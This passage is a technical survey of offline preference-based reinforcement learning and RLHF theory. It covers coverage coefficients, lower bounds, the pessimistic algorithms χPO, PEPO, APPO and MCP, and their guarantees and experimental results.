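This can be much larger than the coefficient of one good policy. Suppose a task has ten steps with two possible actions at each, and the data-collecting policy picks action 1 with probability 0.9. The policy that always picks action 1 has C_tr = (1/0.9)¹⁰ ≈ 2.9, while the policy that always picks action 2 has C_tr = 10¹⁰. If a pessimistic algorithm has the first policy as its target, its guarantee depends only on the coefficient of 2.9. Plain maximisation may return any policy, so a general guarantee for it has to allow for 10¹⁰.

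The last coefficient looks at one step at a time. With d_h^π(s, a) for the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ₀,ₕ(s, a) for the same probability in the data,

$$C_{\text{st}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_{0,h}(s,a)} .$$

A simple example shows how the trajectory version grows. Each step has one state and two actions. The data-collecting policy chooses between the actions by a fair coin toss at every step, and it generates both members of each pair. The target policy always picks action 1.

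| Steps H | C_st | C_tr | C_r, any reward on trajectories | C_r, reward a sum over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 23 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 724 | 3.2 |

The last two columns are √((2^H − 1)/2) and √(H/2). If the reward can be any function of the trajectory, only the target's own trajectory says anything certain about its reward, and that trajectory turns up once in a million runs at H = 20. If the reward is a sum over steps, the comparisons only have to settle one number per step. The required number of comparisons grows with C_r², so at 20 steps the difference between the two columns is a factor of about 50,000. (The other terms in the bound differ too, because a class of sums is also much smaller.)

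### Every step covered, and nothing learned

In offline reinforcement learning with observed rewards, a small C_st is enough to learn a good policy under standard conditions. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough when the data are comparisons of trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps.

The construction needs only two steps and two actions. Half of the stored trajectories take action 1 and then action 2, and the other half take action 2 and then action 1. In one world, action 1 earns 1 at each step and action 2 earns nothing; in the other, the rewards are swapped. Every stored trajectory earns exactly 1 in both worlds, so every label is a fair coin toss and no number of labels can distinguish the worlds. The best policy in each world repeats the rewarded action and earns 2. Any policy's expected total rewards in the two worlds add up to 2, so whatever policy an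 algorithm returns falls short of the best by at least 1 in at least one world.

No stored trajectory in the construction repeats an action, so the trajectory coefficient C_tr is infinite. Yet each action appears in half of the data at each step, so C_st = 2. The general theorem shows that for any C above 1, there are problems with C_st ≤ C on which every algorithm has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times min(C − 1, 1), no matter how many comparisons it uses.

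Zhan and colleagues present this as the first theoretical separation between preference-based and standard offline reinforcement learning. The difficulty comes more from judging whole trajectories than from comparing them. If a labeller instead scored each trajectory's total reward, every score would be 1 and the worlds would remain indistinguishable. Scoring each step would distinguish them with one trajectory.

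A further theorem shows that the dependence on C_tr is unavoidable. For problems with C_tr ≤ C, every algorithm has an expected shortfall, in the worst case, of at least a constant times

$$\min\Big\{C-1,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{C-1}{N}}\Big\}.$$

For large C, the proof uses data in which one kind of trajectory has a share of 1/C and a reward slightly above or below that of the other kind. Only about 2N/C of the pairs contain one trajectory of each kind, and the other pairs don't help determine which kind has the higher reward, so a reward difference smaller than about √(C/N) goes undetected. Since C_r is at most √C_tr, the upper bound for FREEHAND has the same dependence on C_tr and N, apart from logarithmic factors.

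(One supporting claim is less tidy. A proposition in the paper promises an example with C_st = C and C_tr = C^H, but its proof builds one in which C_tr is infinite. The coin-tossing task above supplies the missing example for C = 2, and a data-collecting policy that picks the target's action with probability 1/C supplies it for other values.)

### What changes when one policy collects the data

A result from June 2026 seems to contradict the first of these lower bounds. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, obtain a bound from trajectory comparisons that contains only the state-action coefficient, which they write C_sa. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits a reward for each step to comparisons of whole trajectories, estimates policy values pessimistically, and improves the policy over many rounds. With enough rounds and function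 classes that satisfy its assumptions exactly, the shortfall from the best policy π* in the class is, with high probability, of order

$$\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{\alpha_C}}\left[H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c_C\,H\,C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right]$$

up to logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons and α_C and c_C are constants of the preference model.

The bound depends on an inequality about errors that add up over a trajectory. Let g(s, a) be the error of a fitted reward at one step. Then for data from the policy μ,

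$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2\;\le\; H\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

If the fitted reward gives accurate totals on the data, it also gives accurate totals for the target policy, with the error increasing by a factor that grows with H rather than 2^H.

The inequality fails in the construction with the two worlds, where the rewards differ by g = 1 for action 1 and g = −1 for action 2. These differences cancel on every stored trajectory, so the right-hand side is 0, but the left-hand side is 4 because the target repeats an action. If a single policy instead generates the data by choosing each action with probability ½ at each step, the total difference is 2, 0 or −2 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. Its mean square is 2, and the inequality holds because 4 ≤ 2 × 2 × 2.

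The two results are consistent because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Ren and Xie assume that both trajectories in a pair come from one Markov policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and step. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories. With one state per step, a Markov policy chooses its second action independently of its first, so it cannot produce data in which the two actions always differ but each appears half of the time. A company could produce such data by pooling the logs of two deterministic controllers, one that goes left and then right and one that goes right and then left, and nothing can be learned from the resulting dataset.

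| | Upper bound of Zhan and colleagues | Their lower bound for C_st | Bound of Ren and Xie |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | any bounded function of the trajectory | sum over steps | sum over steps |
| Stored trajectories | any two distributions | chosen so that errors cancel | independent runs of one Markov policy |
| Required coverage | target trajectories, as far as the reward class can tell them apart | a small C_st is not enough | a small C_sa for the best policy in the class |
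| Function classes | contain the true reward | not applicable | contain the true reward, and value functions that satisfy completeness |

Completeness is an additional requirement on the class of value functions, which estimate the reward still to come from each state and action. For every policy, candidate reward and value function under consideration, the reward at one step plus the expected value at the next must also lie, at least approximately, in the class. Enlarging the class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because the class must then also contain the corresponding sums for each added function.

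For language models, C_sa offers no gain over C_tr. The state is the entire text so far, so a state-action pair at the last step is a complete response, and C_sa equals C_tr. C_sa helps in problems such as controlling robots or treating patients, where many different histories lead to the same state.

Labeling whole trajectories rather than individual steps can require more data, even with good coverage. Ren and Xie show that when each trajectory has one noisy numerical score for its total reward, reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the worst case, with matching upper and lower bounds at constant coverage. They compare this with a known lower bound of H³/ε² for rewards observed at every step. The hard case has deterministic transitions and two actions, so the extra factor of H comes only from combining H rewards into one label.

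### The price of a wide reward range

The factor κ, one over the smallest slope of the link function, is about 150 when rewards can differ by up to 5 and 22,000 when they can differ by up to 10. At a difference of 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons. These rare wins are the only evidence of how large the difference is, so a dataset with 10,000 such pairs will usually contain none and can't distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 20.

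The bounds multiply the shortfall by κ and therefore the required number of comparisons by κ², which is more than measuring a single lead requires. The standard error of an estimated lead after n comparisons is about √(κ/n), so measuring a lead of 5 to within 0.1 takes about 15,000 comparisons, whereas scaling with κ² would give more than 2 million. The theorem also uses the slope at the flattest part of the curve for every pair, although two responses of similar quality fall near the middle, where 1/slope is only 4. The lower bounds of Zhan and colleagues contain no factor of κ, so it is unclear how much of this factor is unavoidable.

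Long tasks make the problem worse. If each step can earn up to 1, total rewards over H steps can differ by up to H, and κ grows like e^H, reaching about 485 million at 20 steps. Ren and Xie treat the preference model as fixed and include its effect in the constants α_C and c_C. But a constant that converts choice probabilities into differences in total reward must hold over the whole range from 0 to H, and it gets worse as the curve flattens. Their H² should therefore not be taken as the full dependence on task length.

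### Faster rates and what they measure

Two lines of work prove rates faster than 1/√n, each by changing the conditions.

One adds the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy to the definition of success. The penalty is η⁻¹ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, so a small η means a strong penalty. For rewards observed with noise, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, prove that a pessimistic algorithm has a shortfall of order

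$$\frac{\eta\,SAC}{n}\ \text{ if }\ \eta\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{n}{SAC}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise,}$$

up to logarithms. S is the number of prompts, A the number of responses to each, and C the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Lower bounds match in both regimes. With 100 prompts, ten responses each, C = 10 and n = 100,000, the switch comes at η ≈ 3.

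The fast rate arises because the penalised objective is flat around its optimum. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^{ηr(y)}, and an error in the estimated reward changes these probabilities only slightly. The resulting loss is about η/2 times the variance of the error, and both fall like 1/n.

But this loss is measured against the best penalised policy, which may be mediocre by the true reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a, b and c equal probability in the three-response example. With η = 1, the penalised optimum still gives c 13% of the time and its performance is 0.08, while always giving b achieves 0.4. With η = 10, the penalised optimum's performance rises to 0.39. High performance by the true reward therefore requires η to grow with the amount of data. The shortfall from a target at KL divergence k from the reference is then at most about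 k/η + ηSAC/n, and the best choice of η returns the rate to 1/√n.

The other line of work uses gaps between the rewards of responses. If the best response leads all others by a clear margin, even an inaccurate estimate can rank it first. Chen and Tan, in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, study linear rewards with finitely many prompts and responses and one best response per prompt. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, estimates the lead of one response over another by writing the difference between their feature vectors as a weighted sum of the feature differences between pairs that people compared. It picks the weights that minimise the variance, applies them to the log-odds of the observed win rates, and returns the response with the highest estimated reward, without using pessimism.

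Chen and Tan prove that, for a large enough number of comparisons n, the expected shortfall is at most exp(−n/(Kh)), where K is a constant that depends on the reward range and h is the hardness of the problem. The hardness is the largest value of γ/Δ² among the responses that aren't the best. For each such response, Δ is its gap to the best one, and γ is the sum over pairs of the pair's squared weight divided by its share of the comparisons. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound whose exponent has the same order.

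In the three-response example, the gap between b and c is 1.4. Of the 1,004 comparisons, 1,000 are between b and a and 4 are between c and a, so γ ≈ 1,004/1,000 + 1,004/4 ≈ 252 and h ≈ 252/1.4² ≈ 129. Choosing the response with the highest estimate then fails 6% of the time. With ten times the data in the same proportions, c has 40 comparisons and the chance of failure drops to roughly one in 100,000.

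This is consistent with the 1/√N lower bound, because the proof of that bound uses different hard problems for each N, with a gap always just too small to detect. For a fixed problem, the gap becomes detectable once there are enough comparisons, but if Δ is 0.01, that takes well over 10,000 even with perfect coverage. Chen and Tan give a separate bound that holds for all n and falls like 1/√n.

It also doesn't contradict the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, in which plain maximisation stays bad however large the dataset is. Only one of the N comparisons in that problem concerns the decisive parameter, so h equals N, n/h stays at 1, and the exponential doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. RL-LOW also requires that the compared differences determine the difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Chen and Tan prove that without this condition, no algorithm's shortfall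 can go to zero on every problem. The condition comes close to requiring coverage of all policies, which pessimism was designed to avoid.

### Accurate on the data, wrong at the optimum

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), shows that for a fixed data distribution that covers every possible input, a sufficiently low error ensures low regret, which is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions under which a reward model can be that accurate and still lead to a policy with high regret.

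A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to a bad policy. Suppose a prompt has two responses. The usual one makes up 99.9% of the data and has a true reward of 0, which the model predicts correctly. The rare one makes up 0.1% and has a true reward of −1, but the model gives it +1. The average error is only 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which would look excellent in an evaluation, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the rare response. To rule this out, the average error must be small relative to the probability of the rarest response. A long text can have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the data-collecting policy, so no achievable error would be small enough.

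The paper shows that similar failures persist despite the penalties used in RLHF. Suppose the data in the example come from the reference policy. The penalised policy then gives the rare response 0.3% of the time with η = 1, which does little harm, but 13% of the time with η = 5 and 96% with η = 10. Whether the penalty protects the user depends on its strength relative to the range of the learned reward.

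### When plain maximisation is enough

The same calculation shows when pessimism is unnecessary. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalised policy can make a response at most e^η times as likely as the reference policy does. This limits how far errors in the reward model can move the policy outside the data. Wu, Shi and colleagues used this limit in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), and Ji and colleagues list the resulting offline bound as η e^η log 𝒩/n, where 𝒩 measures the size of the reward class. The bound holds for preference data when the policy maximises the penalised objective without added pessimism. The factor η e^η is 2.7 for η = 1 and about 220,000 for η = 10, so the result explains good performance close to the reference policy but very little further from it.

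Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, goes further and argues that even the 1/n rate understates plain maximisation, because it measures how well one recovers a whole distribution over responses. Many applications use the reward model only to pick the best response. For that task, with both responses in each pair drawn from the reference policy, Kang proves that the expected regret of the top-ranked response is at most

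$$2\,\Delta_{\max}\,N_0\,e^{-c_0 n},\qquad c_0=\frac{\gamma_0^2}{128\,(\log 2+2B)^2}.$$

Here Δ_max is the largest possible loss, N₀ is the size of a finite grid that approximates the reward class, and B is a bound on the rewards. The constant γ₀ is a lower bound on how much worse any candidate with the wrong top response fits the preferences, on average over the data distribution. Such a candidate can fit the sample best only if sampling error closes this gap, and the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

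Rare responses make γ₀ tiny. In the two-response example, the mistaken reward model fits worse only on the 0.2% of pairs that contain both responses, so γ₀ is at most 0.0009. It then takes more than a billion comparisons to reduce the bound by a factor of e. A direct calculation for the example gives about 4,400, so the constant is very loose, but the number of comparisons still grows in proportion to the rarity of the response. The theorem is compatible with *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* because it applies to a data distribution and reward class fixed in advance, while the earlier paper's result concerns distributions that break the guarantee once the error is fixed.

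Kang requires a minimum margin between the best and second-best response under every candidate reward in the class, not only the true one. This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose two candidate rewards have different best responses, and we can change one gradually into the other, as we can by adjusting a network's weights. At some point the top two responses must tie, which the assumption forbids. In a class that varies continuously, all candidates must therefore have the same best response, so no data is needed to identify it. The theorem adds something new only for finite classes and others with gaps between their members.

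Kang's simulation has six responses per prompt, drawn uniformly, and a true margin of at least 0.27. Over 200 repetitions with up to 1,000 comparisons, an exponential curve fitted the falling regret better than a 1/n curve did (R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale). Kang notes that the class of rewards fitted in the simulation violates the margin assumption, since it includes a reward under which all responses tie. Chen and Tan's result better explains such a curve, because it requires a gap only under the true reward. Also, because the six responses are equally common, none is sampled so rarely that maximisation could favour it on the basis of a reward overestimated from little data.

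### Real numbers in a bound

The bound of Zhu and colleagues for linear rewards is the easiest to evaluate. Leaving out the small regularisation term and setting the unspecified constant to 1, it becomes

$$\varepsilon\approx C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

For a language model whose last layer has d = 4,096 features, with N = 100,000 comparisons, a largest reward difference of 5, δ = 0.05 and ideal coverage (C_r = 1), the bound is ε ≈ 1 × 150 × 0.20 ≈ 30. Two policies can't differ by more than 5 in expected reward, so the bound excludes nothing. Bringing ε down to 0.5 would take about 370 million comparisons. Even that assumes optimistic coverage. If the target policy gives some responses 100 times as often as the data do, C_r can be 10, which multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 100.

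| Features d | Largest reward difference | ε with 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5 | 30 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.16 |

Only the last row is informative. It would suit a narrow task with a hundred well-chosen features, where the better of two responses never wins more than 73% of the time. For a large model, the formula can't certify the resulting policy, but it can still guide data collection, since it shows that covering the target's responses and comparing responses of similar quality help more than adding random pairs.

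## Which practical algorithms carry such a guarantee?

FREEHAND computes each policy's worst-case lead over a reference, across all rewards that fit the comparisons, and returns the policy for which this lead is largest. In the three-response example, one can find this policy by checking all 10,000 candidate rewards. With fifty such responses, the same grid has 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. For a neural network, the candidates are all settings of the weights that fit the data nearly as well as the best one.

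The search for the worst reward sits inside the search for the best policy. Whenever the policy changes, the algorithm has to find the worst reward again, and with unknown dynamics the worst transition model too. Linear rewards allow a formula for this inner minimum. Neural networks don't, and gradient descent may stop before it gets there. This does more harm here than in ordinary training, because a search that misses the worst reward makes the policy look better than its true worst case. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem intractable for general function classes. They argue from the nested searches and give no formal proof of hardness. (Such a proof wouldn't settle much. Fitting even a tiny neural network exactly is NP-hard in the worst case, yet gradient descent usually fits large ones well.)

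### A heavier penalty inside DPO

For language models, one way round the problem starts from DPO. Let β be the weight of the KL penalty, which is 1/η in the earlier notation, and let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) be the likelihood ratio of a response. The best penalised policy for a reward r is proportional to π_ref(y|x)e^{r(x,y)/β}, and solving this for r gives β log z plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we put this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so DPO can fit the policy directly by maximising

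$$\sum_{n}\log\sigma\big(\beta\log z_n^{+}-\beta\log z_n^{-}\big),$$

where z⁺ belongs to the preferred response and z⁻ to the other one. The result is the policy that ordinary KL-penalised RLHF would derive from the best-fitting reward, with the same weakness for responses that have little evidence.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one function in this loss. Their algorithm, χPO, replaces log z with

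$$\phi(z)=z+\log z$$

and clips the difference inside σ to the range from −2r_max to 2r_max. (They call φ a link function, but the curve that turns rewards into choices is still the logistic one.) The added z corresponds to a second penalty, the χ²-divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb E_\pi[\log z],\qquad D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb E_\pi[z]-1\big).$$

The KL penalty is kept because, with χ² alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy.

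The two penalties differ most for rare responses. In the earlier example, a response that makes up 0.1% of the data is 1 worse than the usual one, but its fitted reward is 1 higher. A policy that gives this response half the time has z = 500 for it and gains 0.5 in fitted reward. Its KL-divergence from the reference policy is 2.8 and its χ²-divergence is 125. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.28, which is less than the gain, while the χ² penalty is 12.5, which is far more. At this β, the χPO optimum gives the bad response 0.9% of the time, compared with the 96% found earlier for the KL penalty alone.

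The same caution applies when the fitted reward is right. If the rare response's true reward were 1, the KL-penalised policy's performance would be 0.96 and χPO's would be 0.009. For χPO to give the rare response half the time, β would have to be about 0.002.

A penalty of this size matches the possible error. Let e(y) be the error of the fitted reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[e]\big|=\big|\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[z\,e]\big|\le\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb E_\pi[z]=1+2D_{\chi^2}.$$

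C^π is a coverage coefficient, the average of the ratio whose maximum is C_tr. In the example, the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.063 and C^π is about 250. The inequality allows an overestimate of √250 × 0.063 ≈ 1.0, and the actual overestimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Subtracting a large enough multiple of C^π from the fitted performance therefore gives a lower bound on the true performance, up to a term that is the same for every policy. So χPO is pessimistic without searching a confidence set. The KL-divergence in the example is 2.8, which is far too small to offset errors of this kind.

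The theorem of Huang and colleagues states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all target policies at once,

$$J(\pi_{\text{target}})-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2r_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta C+\frac{V^2e^{4r_{\max}}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

C is the target's coefficient, n the number of comparisons and |Π| the number of policies in the class. For any policy in the class, the implied rewards of two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V. The theorem assumes the Bradley-Terry model with rewards between 0 and r_max, and responses drawn independently from π_ref. The class must contain the optimal policy for the true reward under the combined penalty.

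With β tuned to the target, the last two terms shrink to the size of the first. Someone who doesn't know C can set β proportional to 1/√n, but the bound then contains C instead of √C, which makes it ten times larger when C = 100. For every target, some β would achieve √C, but Huang and colleagues leave open how to choose it from data. The constant e^{2r_max} is also large, at about 22,000 for r_max = 5, whereas κ in the bound for FREEHAND is then about 150.

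DPO can do much worse than χPO with the same data. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which DPO's shortfall decreases only as 1/log n for every choice of β, while χPO's decreases as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, reaching a shortfall of 0.01 takes χPO 10,000 comparisons and DPO about 10⁴³. Adding an imitation term to DPO, as several earlier papers propose, doesn't help in this problem.

The experiments compare χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries, with three random seeds per setting. At β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, the usual choice for DPO, χPO's win rate was 56.5% and DPO's was 55.8%, a difference within the standard error. At β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO's win rate was 51.6% and DPO's was 0.5%. χPO's advantage is thus mainly that its win rate falls less under a bad setting. Longer training still hurt χPO, whose win rate at β = 0.05 fell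 from 56.5% after one pass to 48.0% after four. The theorem can't explain this drop because it describes the exact maximiser of the objective and doesn't take the number of training passes into account.

### Data from an unknown source

χPO's penalty measures evidence correctly only if the reference policy produced the stored responses. Developers often train on responses from other models, whose probabilities they can't obtain. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4.

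*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simulation with three responses that χPO can fail when the reference policy rarely gives a response that is common in the data. The best response makes up 93% of the data and has a mean reward 0.5 above the others, but the reference policy gives it with probability 0.00025. The χ² penalty depends on the reference policy, so it is largest for this response, although the data cover it best. A policy that always gives it has z = 4,000, so even with β = 0.001 the penalty is about 2, four times the gain in reward. If χPO used the exact mean rewards, it would still give the best response only 12% of the time.

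PEPO replaces this penalty with disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then gives every response the lowest probability that any of the L policies assigns to it, and rescales these probabilities.

The unlucky dataset from the three-response example, in which c wins three of its four comparisons, shows why this works. Splitting it four ways gives each part about 250 comparisons of a with b and one of a with c. The fitted lead of b over a varies little between parts, and the lowest of the four is typically about 0.27. Response c loses its only comparison in one part, so the policy trained on that part ranks c far below a, and taking the minimum keeps that low value. The split doesn't help in the 0.5% of datasets where c wins all four comparisons.

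PEPO also changes the preference model. Under Bradley-Terry, underestimating the chance that b beats a means overestimating the chance that a beats b, so no fitted model can be pessimistic about both. Barla and colleagues add ties as a third outcome, which allows both estimates to be low. The output policy is

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell\le L}\tilde\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\big(-B\,\bar p_{\text{tie}}(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad B=6e^{3r_{\max}},$$

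where p̄_tie is an upper bound on the probability of a tie. In the analysis it is large for responses with few comparisons, so it also covers the case in which c wins all four.

The theorem applies to finite lists of prompts and responses. With L = ⌈3.5 log(|X||A|/δ)⌉ policies, the shortfall in KL-penalised performance is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,e^{r_{\max}}\,|X|\,|A|^2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

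up to logarithms and powers of r_max. |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses, N is the number of comparisons, and C is the target's coefficient with the data-collecting policy in the denominator. The user has to know neither that policy nor C. But the factor |A|² excludes real text. Ten-token answers from a vocabulary of 50,000 already make |A| about 10⁴⁷. Huang and colleagues' bound contains only the logarithm of the size of the policy class, and Barla and colleagues name combining the two advantages as an open problem.

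In a simulation with twenty responses, the formula gives an ensemble of 21 policies for δ = 0.05, but an ensemble of three performed best.

Barla and colleagues trained four language models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, a set of test instructions. DPO's win rate rose and then dropped as training continued, while PEPO's stayed higher. PEPO's best win rates also exceeded those of χPO and of DPO with an imitation term. χPO's theorem assumes that the reference policy generated the data, which wasn't the case here, and Barla and colleagues expect a smaller gap when that assumption holds.

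PEPO's theorem doesn't cover the tested versions either. The implementation sets p̄_tie to a constant, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so the penalty for rarely compared responses disappears. Without that penalty, Barla and colleagues could prove only a bound that still depends partly on coverage of all policies. Most of the large experiments also take the minimum token by token instead of over whole responses, which makes generation three times as fast. A version that samples whole responses did better on an 8-billion-parameter model, with a win rate of 72.7% after one pass, compared with 67.8% for the token-by-token version. That version replaces the minimum with the average minus 0.1 standard deviations, but the proof needs √(L − 1) standard deviations.

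### A game between policy and reward

Robots and patients require an algorithm for trajectories with unknown dynamics. APPO, the algorithm of Kang and Oh, replaces the confidence set with a price for departing from the best-fitting reward r̂. For the current policy π, it looks for the reward that minimises

$$G(\pi;r)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tau^0,\tau^1}\Big[\big|\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau^0)-\hat r(\tau^1)\big)\big|\Big],$$

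where G is the lead of π over the data-collecting policy and the average runs over pairs of stored trajectories. It then improves the policy against that reward, and the two steps alternate.

The three-response example shows the effect of λ, with a as the reference and the average taken over the stored pairs. In the unlucky dataset, for the policy that always gives c, lowering c's reward by 1 reduces the policy's lead over a by 1 and adds λ × 4/1,004 to the penalty. With λ = 2, the added penalty is 0.008, so c's reward drops to the bottom of the allowed range. For the policy that always gives b, lowering b's reward by 1 would add 1.99 to the penalty, which is more than it takes off the lead, so b keeps its fitted lead of 0.40 and the algorithm picks it. In general, a response loses reward here only if the policy gives it more than λ times as often as it appears in the data. With λ above 251,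 even c keeps its fitted reward, and the algorithm picks c, as plain maximisation would.

G, the measure of π's lead, still depends on what π would do in an environment the algorithm can't run. Kang and Oh use the performance difference lemma to express this lead as an average, over the stored states, of how much better π's actions are than the stored ones. So the algorithm searches over value functions instead of rewards. Each value function f implies a reward for every step, equal to its current value minus its expected value at the next step. The full procedure follows.

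1. Fit r̂ to M labelled comparisons, and fit a transition model to N unlabelled pairs of trajectories from the data-collecting policy.
2. For the current policy, find the value function f whose implied reward minimises the objective above.
3. Multiply the probability of each action by e^{ηf(s,a)}, where η is now a step size, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds and return an equal mixture of all T policies.

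The theorem assumes that the reward and transition classes contain the truth, that the value class ℱ contains the value function of every policy under every candidate reward, and that the coefficient C_tr of the optimal policy is finite. If λ is slightly above C_tr, then with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall from the optimal policy is at most of order

$$C_{\text{tr}}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2H\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{M}}+r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\max\{HT\log(H|\mathcal F|/\delta),\,\log(H|\mathcal P|/\delta)\}}{N}}+r_{\max}H\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}} .$$

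Here |ℛ| and |𝒫| are the sizes of the reward and transition classes, and |A| is the number of actions. More rounds reduce the last term and increase the middle one. Halving the target shortfall therefore takes four times as many labelled comparisons and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories, whereas FREEHAND would need four times as many of both. Kang and Oh present this as a trade-off for a computationally tractable algorithm. The user also has to choose λ without knowing C_tr.

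### Planning against the worst model

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the value class. Their algorithm, Model-based Conservative Planning (MCP), takes the comparisons, a reference distribution μ_ref over trajectories, and two penalty weights. It fits a reward and a transition model by maximum likelihood. In each round it looks for the reward r and transition model P that minimise

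$$J(\pi;r,P)-\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]+\lambda_1E_1(r)+\lambda_2E_2(P).$$

E₁ is the same kind of discrepancy as in APPO, and E₂ measures how far P departs from the fitted transition model on the stored steps. The policy update has the same form as APPO's, but its exponent uses the total reward that the worst-case model predicts after each action. The output is again the mixture of the policies from all rounds.

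For any target with finite coverage coefficients, the theorem bounds the shortfall, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a sum of terms of order

$$r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log|A|}{T}},\qquad \kappa r_{\max}C_R\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_R/\delta)}{N}},\qquad r_{\max}(C_P+M_P)H\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N_P/\delta)}{N}} .$$

N is the number of comparisons, and 𝒩_R and 𝒩_P measure the sizes of the two classes. C_R and C_P describe how well the data cover the target, while M_P depends on the algorithm's intermediate policies. It is the largest ratio, over all rounds, between the transition model's error on the states the current policy visits and its error on the data. If one intermediate policy visits states absent from the data, M_P can be enormous even when the data cover the target perfectly. The bound therefore lacks the main benefit of FREEHAND's, which depends only on the target's coverage.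 The theorem also sets λ₂ in proportion to √(C_P M_P), but M_P can't be computed beforehand because it depends on the run, which λ₂ itself affects. Kang and Oh's argument produces no such term, so M_P may come from the method of proof rather than the problem.

Wang and Zhou also derive a corollary, which they call safe policy improvement, that bounds how far the learned policy's performance can fall below that of the data-collecting policy. However, the bound still allows some drop, and it includes the term M_P.

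### Scores on simulated robot tasks

Both algorithms have results on the same eight datasets from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments. Wang and Zhou's labels come from the simulator's true reward, although they describe them as real human feedback. A segment is preferred if its total reward is more than 12.5 higher than the other's, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie, so the labels don't follow the Bradley-Terry model either.

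The table gives success rates in percent with 1,000 comparisons. The competing method, MR, has no guarantee for preference data. It fits a reward function and passes it to an ordinary offline reinforcement learning method.

| Task | MR | APPO | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 8.5 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 0.5 | 63.0 | 69.7 |
| box-close | 27.0 | 34.2 | 10.5 |
| dial-turn | 69.4 | 81.4 | 48.4 |
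| sweep | 87.5 | 17.4 | 20.8 |
| sweep-into | 26.0 | 18.2 | 34.1 |
| drawer-open | 98.4 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| lever-pull | 89.0 | 77.0 | 83.3 |
| Mean | 50.8 | 56.1 | 53.6 |

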